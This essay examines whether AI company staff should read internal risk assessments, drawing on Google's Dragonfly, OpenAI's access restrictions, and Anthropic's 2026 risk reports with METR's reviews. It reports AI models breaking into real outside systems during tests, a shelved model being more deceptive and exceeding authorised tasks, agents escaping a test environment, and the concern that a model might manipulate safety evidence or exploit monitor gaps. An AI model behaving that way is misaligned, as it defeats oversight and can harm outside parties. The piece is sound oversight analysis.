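The project's own reviewers seem to have struggled too. The Intercept reported that managers had kept privacy and security staff out of important meetings, and that leaders avoided taking notes to leave less of a paper trail. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked on the privacy review before leaving Google, said that the head of the China business did not think such teams should question his product decisions. Google gave a different account, saying that Dragonfly was exploratory, that many privacy and security engineers had advised on it, and that it had never got far enough for the final privacy review that every product must pass.

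In July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had terminated Dragonfly. Employees were not solely responsible, since politicians, including Vice President Mike Pence, had also attacked the project. Staff mostly objected to the purpose of Maven and Dragonfly, and did not find a technical mistake in either. Still, they organized against Maven within months of the contract's start, whereas Dragonfly had been running for more than a year before most of them heard of it, and its specialist reviewers had not been able to stop it.

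Google then became less open. At a staff meeting in August 2018, executives stopped discussing Dragonfly when they learned a New York Times reporter was posting their remarks online as they spoke. In 2019 the company warned employees that they could be fired for opening documents marked "need to know" without permission, and replaced its weekly question-and-answer meetings with monthly ones. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said leaks had made it harder to talk candidly at the weekly meetings.

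That November, Google fired four employees. Google said they had systematically searched for and shared material outside their jobs, but the employees said the company was punishing them for organizing. In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, filed a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully firing at least one of them.

Wide access at Google gave staff power, and executives responded by reducing that access. An AI company that opens its risk assessments should expect to be tempted to do the same after the first embarrassing leak. Restricting access would be harder if the company had already made a promise to its board or the public about who could read the assessments.

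### Leaks, theft and lawsuits

Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a given report, the chance that somebody does is about 18% with 200 readers and 86% with 2,000. A leak may embarrass the company or help a competitor. It may also be dangerous, because a full assessment could describe unfixed software flaws or which step in making a pathogen the model helped with.

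Material shared with staff can also be stolen. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technology and stole details of the technology's design, but did not reach the systems that held the models. A forum for debating risk reports would be an equally attractive target.

OpenAI had tightened access considerably by mid-2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. The changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building the model through distillation, or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, describes a policy called "information tenting", which keeps sensitive algorithms and new products from employees outside the project.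 OpenAI used it while developing its o1 model. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person as saying of the restrictions, "You either had everything or nothing," and adds that OpenAI has since refined the approach.

Tenting is a reasonable defense against spies and careless conversation. It does little against distillation, because anyone who can use the product can collect its outputs. It also weakens review, since an engineer outside the tent can't point out a mistake in a project they are not supposed to know about.

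AI models are a newer reason for secrecy. Anthropic suggests that when models have extensive access to a company's systems, developers will probably need to compartmentalize internally to limit a model's opportunities for sabotage. AI agents that work for employees may be able to open whatever those employees can, so a report explaining what the monitors miss could reach the models being monitored.

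Courts can obtain documents too. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, the other side could demand the company's risk assessments, and a frank sentence such as "some attackers will get through" would sound bad to a jury. Companies change how they write for this reason. In 2024, the federal judge who ruled that Google had illegally monopolized online search also criticized its efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had encouraged staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, and its internal chats were deleted after 24 hours by default. Google said it took its duty to preserve evidence seriously.

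Keeping an assessment within a committee gives limited legal protection, because a court can usually demand a document however many people have read it. Wide circulation can weaken a claim that the document is confidential legal advice, and it produces hundreds of comments that lawyers can also demand. But a written warning may help the company's defence if the company responded properly, though an ignored warning may be the best evidence against it.

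### Redaction and tiers of access

A company can reduce most of these risks without going back to a closed committee. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for several clearance levels, with permissions tailored to each job and separate controls for different kinds of material. It wanted to limit the damage from an attack and the risk from its own employees. The most sensitive material included training techniques as well as the models.

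Anthropic's current policy applies a similar idea to its risk reports, which some staff see in full and others see with light redactions. The main reasons it lists for redacting something are legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Intellectual property is the easiest to abuse, because almost anything about how a company trains a model could count as a trade secret.

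Dividing the material into tiers lets a company avoid choosing between sharing everything and sharing nothing, but readers in the lower tiers can't check some of the claims.

| Material | Full version for | Summary for other staff | What other staff can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests on pathogens | Cleared biologists | Number of participants and success rates | Whether the test covered the hardest step |
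| Unfixed software flaws | Security staff | Number and severity | Whether the severity ratings are right |
| Training methods | Cleared researchers from several teams | A broad description of what changed | Whether training taught the model to pass the tests |
| Attacks that beat the safeguards | Safeguards staff and a cleared outsider to the team | Overall refusal rate | Whether the failures include the worst requests |

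The last row matters for a figure like Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, because a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't tell whether most of the failures involved the most dangerous requests.

Redaction can also hide a weak argument, even unintentionally. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version of a report and aims to give a brief reason, but it makes no such promise about the staff version. When outsiders review a report, they comment on whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any missing material bears on their disagreements with the company.

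A company could do much the same for its own staff at every launch by marking each gap, giving the reason for it, and naming a cleared colleague from another team who has read the missing passage. A reader who suspected that a gap hid something important could ask that colleague whether the conclusion still held, without learning the secret. The colleague should be free to say that it didn't, and the project's manager should have no part in the colleague's next appraisal.

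## What has happened where AI company staff could read risk assessments

Since early 2026, Anthropic has let large numbers of its employees read its risk reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of them. This case provides the fullest public record of what happens when staff can read a company's whole argument about risk, though the record is based mainly on two reports, from February and August 2026.

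### How Anthropic's rules developed

Anthropic arrived in stages at its current process, in which colleagues comment on a draft before the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added internal critique and outside expert input to its assessments of capabilities and safeguards |
| February 2026 | Introduced regular risk reports |
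| April 2, 2026 | Revised how it uses internal feedback on the reports |
| April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers |
| July 2026 | Stopped guaranteeing the full report to all regular-clearance staff, and guaranteed it to at least 200 employees instead |

The July version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

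Other regular-clearance staff now get a lightly redacted version, because Anthropic thinks some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to share with all of them, especially as the company grows. Its change log lists no earlier change to the sharing rule, so all regular-clearance staff were probably entitled to the full report from February until July.

The effect of the cut depends on who the 200 are, and the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses them. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and ten of them know that a redacted passage is wrong. If the company picks 200 readers at random, the chance of including any of the ten is only about 50%. The odds would improve if it picked people who work on the subject, but might get worse if it picked people whom executives find agreeable.

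The policy sets no minimum comment period and doesn't require Anthropic to answer objections or publish how many it received. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but that reviewer could confirm that staff gave feedback without checking whether it changed anything. Unlike many companies, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public, though they presumably still have to keep technical secrets.

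### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic first tried the process on a report about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that its models might take on their own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Two other employees wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an independent one.

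Anthropic (2025) gave its internal and external reviewers the passages it withheld from the public and asked them whether withholding them was appropriate. Other technical employees could also read those passages, but Anthropic published no review by them. It released the internal and external reviews with the report, so anyone can compare how the two groups judged the same argument. A future trial could ask a random sample of other technical staff to review the report, to see whether they raise anything that both groups of specialists missed.

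The pilot came too late to affect a launch. It covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which people were already using, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic finished the main draft on August 20, 2025, and published the report on October 28. After the reviews, it edited the report to describe the existing situation more clearly, not to introduce new safeguards. A reviewer who found a serious weakness might still have improved the protections on the next model.

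### METR's objection to the February report

The first report under the new rules, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic rated three of them "very low", adding "but not negligible" to two. It rated the fourth, helping moderately well-funded groups make new biological or chemical weapons, as low but with substantial uncertainty.

METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's risk assessment on automated research, which covers the risk that AI speeds up science so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries or helps AI systems with dangerous goals. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. METR did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". The conclusion may still have been right, but a risk assessment should give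 readers good reasons to believe it.

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff, who were all rating their own employer's models. Such a survey is a reasonable way to learn how useful a model is in daily work, but it can easily miss the few people who disagree. If one in ten researchers held a different view, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time, and if one in twenty did, about 44% of the time.

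Besides the public version, METR saw five redacted passages, the survey questions and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. The draft shows that someone inside the company had also reviewed the report, yet METR still found its argument inadequate. The internal reviewers may have missed the weakness, or they may have pointed it out and failed to persuade others. A published list of objections and answers would let outsiders tell which happened.

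In March, METR reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

### Safeguards that did not run

In August, Anthropic disclosed a larger problem with the February report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic conceded that the report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

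Anthropic had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but Anthropic's own teams had produced most of them, and nearly all the others came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk. But it said the discovery made it more likely that it has other undiscovered problems of this kind, and it raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

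This is weak evidence against open review, even though so many employees were allowed to read the February report. The gap had existed for about nine months when the report came out, and Anthropic closed it within roughly two months. Readers would also have had to notice an omission, which is harder than noticing a false statement. For example, an engineer who maintained the contractor platforms could have read the whole report and found nothing to correct.

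The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic found the gap. If an employee spotted it after reading the report, open review worked, although slowly. If somebody found it during other work, the case is weak evidence about who should review risk assessments. The small group that wrote and approved the report missed the gap, so the case doesn't support leaving review to a small committee.

A company could make such omissions easier to see by listing every way people can access its models. For each one, a named employee would confirm which safeguards run there and when someone last tested them. Staff who worked on a platform missing from the list would then quickly notice its absence.

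### What led to the discoveries

The public record does show what led to the discovery of some of Anthropic's other problems. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors were using its models without permission. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route they had used to get access had been open for several weeks.

Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems belonging to other organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them online. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company noticed them only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

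The search had missed some test runs. Anthropic's staff found these in August, while gathering records to share with METR, and discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had caused a fourth incident in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other incidents as serious.

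METR helped to uncover an incident before it had read any of the records, because Anthropic's staff had to collect them for METR. A company might get some of the same benefit by requiring each project team to give its test records to a colleague from another team. A reviewer who gets only the finished assessment can check its reasoning, but that review gives nobody a reason to go back through the records.

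We still don't know whether anyone had warned Anthropic that this could happen. US congressman Greg Casar's office asked the company and complained that it had not fully answered. If nobody had noticed the risk, Anthropic needed more or better readers, but if an engineer had raised it and nobody had acted, more readers would probably have produced more ignored warnings.

None of the known discoveries began with an employee commenting on a risk report, but this is a biased sample. If a comment leads the authors to correct a draft, the public never sees the mistake, whereas a mistake that everyone misses may appear in the next report and in the newspapers. Open review could therefore catch nine errors out of ten and still look ineffective to outsiders.

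Comparing companies by their published failures has a similar problem, because Anthropic publishes more of its own than its competitors do and would look worse for being candid. Mowshowitz expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones in the August report, and was more surprised that Anthropic disclosed them than that they happened. His favourable view depends on the company not having left out the worst. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". Nobody can tell how many such problems wide reading prevented or failed to prevent, because there is no otherwise identical company that kept its reports within a committee.

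### A disputed rating

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026, covering events up to July 15. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. Senior employees had argued on both sides, and the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company".

Anthropic wrote that its detailed arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, but it chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This was sensible, because a series of surprises is a good reason to trust your arguments less, even if you can't find the mistake in them. The change also suggests that internal disagreement can move a rating, although there is no public record of how many people argued for each side or what persuaded the decision-makers.

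Mowshowitz thought even the new rating was too generous and was inclined to call the risk medium. He doubted many of the supporting arguments and pointed out that Anthropic doesn't strictly define the difference between very low, low and medium risk. Without strict definitions, comparing two employees' ratings doesn't reveal whether they agree about the facts. A company that wants useful comments on its ratings could attach a rough probability to each level.

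### Claude reviews the report

The public learned about the dispute from a review by an AI model. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal documents, code and Slack messages. It asked the model whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. Claude finished in 24 minutes. The review appears as a separate part of that section in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August.

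Claude began by disclosing that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful to the evidence, then made three criticisms:

- Part of the section was more reassuring than the full record justified.
- The argument relied on a system for keeping certain material out of the training data. That system had failed repeatedly, and some of the company's tests had leaked into the training data.
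- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether its models were aligned. Claude thought the company could have published a more abstract account.

Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report without the changes Claude had suggested, but it did give Claude a written answer. The policy does not give employees who comment on a report the right to a written answer.

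The second criticism shows why access to the underlying records is useful. Someone who read only the report could question whether the system for excluding data was reliable, but could not have known how often it had failed. An employee who had dealt with one of the failures might have known about that one. Claude could search the records of many teams at once and, unlike an employee, did not risk annoying a manager or losing a promotion.

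AI reviewers have weaknesses that speed won't fix. Claude has the most obvious conflict of interest of any reviewer discussed so far, and a misaligned model might deliberately give a reassuring review. Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, companies will have to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic could reduce this problem by also using a competitor's model, though it would have to trust that competitor with its secrets. It should also have people check a sample of the records. Its first search for the cybersecurity incidents relied on AI agents and missed the records containing the fourth.

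Claude's review mostly involved comparing a document with the facts, and models seem to be much worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Guessing would score at least as well as that model about 4% of the time, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), and two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

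Choosing between research proposals and judging a launch both require a sense of which considerations matter most, though they are different tasks. For now, a company has better reason to use AI to look for false or missing facts than to ask it whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A human reviewer could then start with a list of contradictions, each linked to the record that supports it.

### METR's reviews of the August report

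METR reviewed two parts of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review of that section as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not search the company's messages or code as Claude had. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

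METR had much more information for the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due to automation. Anthropic had concluded that its research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

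This disagreement affects who must review the reports. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, which the trust had not done when the August report came out. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it revised the definition on July 8, a week before the August report's cut-off date. The revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI is speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down enough to keep overall progress steady. The new definition may well be better, but someone independent needs to check such changes when a company can alter what triggers outside review.

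On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The filing doesn't prove that METR was right about July, since the evidence may have changed over the summer.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic employees who have seen the evidence are among the few people who could judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

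METR's reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after the report. They can improve the next assessment, but they come too late to inform the decision to start using a model. Colleagues who have the draft can object the same day, which is the best practical argument for internal review. Anthropic gets part of that benefit from its feedback stage, and would get more if it guaranteed that the 200 readers received their copies before the decision.

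### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's process is much more closed, and it has stopped a major launch. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the company dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

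This is good evidence that a company can act on bad test results without asking all its staff to read them. OpenAI had a standard, a model that failed it, and one person who was clearly responsible for safety. The standard and the clear responsibility are strengths that supporters of a named decision-maker would also want.

But a clear failure is the easiest case for any review process. A committee's judgement matters more when a model barely passes, or when it passes a test that doesn't measure the right thing. The public also doesn't know whether colleagues outside the safety teams had noticed the same behaviour, or whether they had to press executives to act, so the cancelled release doesn't show whether wider review would have stopped the model sooner.

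The summer attack on Hugging Face would be a more revealing case, because OpenAI's safeguards failed to prevent it. Using it as evidence about open review would require a timeline of what each team knew beforehand, who had written it down, and who had read it. A shared risk assessment might have helped if one team had seen the agents leave their test environment while another assumed they couldn't, but probably not if both teams knew and carried on.

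### Doubts about unreleased models

Reporters are now well aware of employees' private doubts. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

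These people can clearly form views that differ from their employer's, so a shared financial interest hasn't made everyone complacent. We can't tell from the story whether they had raised their concerns internally first, how many colleagues agreed with them, or whether the decision-makers had answered. Unhappy employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

The doubts existed at both companies, although Anthropic gives its staff far more access to risk reports. Wider access evidently didn't remove the disagreement, and may have increased it by showing more people how uncertain the arguments were. That would be no reason to restrict access, because employees who stay calm only because they can't see the evidence aren't much use as reviewers.

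Both companies defended themselves. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and that it might hold back even when doing so was costly. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on November 30, six days after the Axios story, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The timing doesn't show that employees' objections caused the pause, and a company would probably need more than six days to make such a decision.

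One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The proposal would also leave fewer outsiders able to test the models, which would make employees more important as reviewers.

Anthropic has a model that it has no plans to release, which the August report calls Model 2. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release. Before using it widely, Anthropic held a much shorter review, mostly discussions among key people, and tried the model in a few places with better controls.

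A trial of that kind is a sensible precaution, but the review itself is close to a quick review by a small committee. Other employees may not learn its reasoning until the next risk report, which can be up to six months away. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly more risk than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, but by then the model may have been writing the company's code for weeks.
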